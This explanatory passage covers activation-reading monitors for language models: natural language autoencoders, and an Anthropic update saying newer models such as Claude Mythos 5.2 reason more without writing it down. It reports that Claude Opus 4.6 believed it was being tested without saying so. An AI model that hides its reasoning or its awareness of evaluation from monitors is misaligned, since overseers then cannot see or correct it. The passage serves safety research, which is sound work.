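Other tools translate activations into text without such labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards closer reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down, and other methods supported these findings. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and a person or another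 model still has to decide whether a description indicates a problem.

Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. The team previously aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effects and limits that researchers understand poorly.
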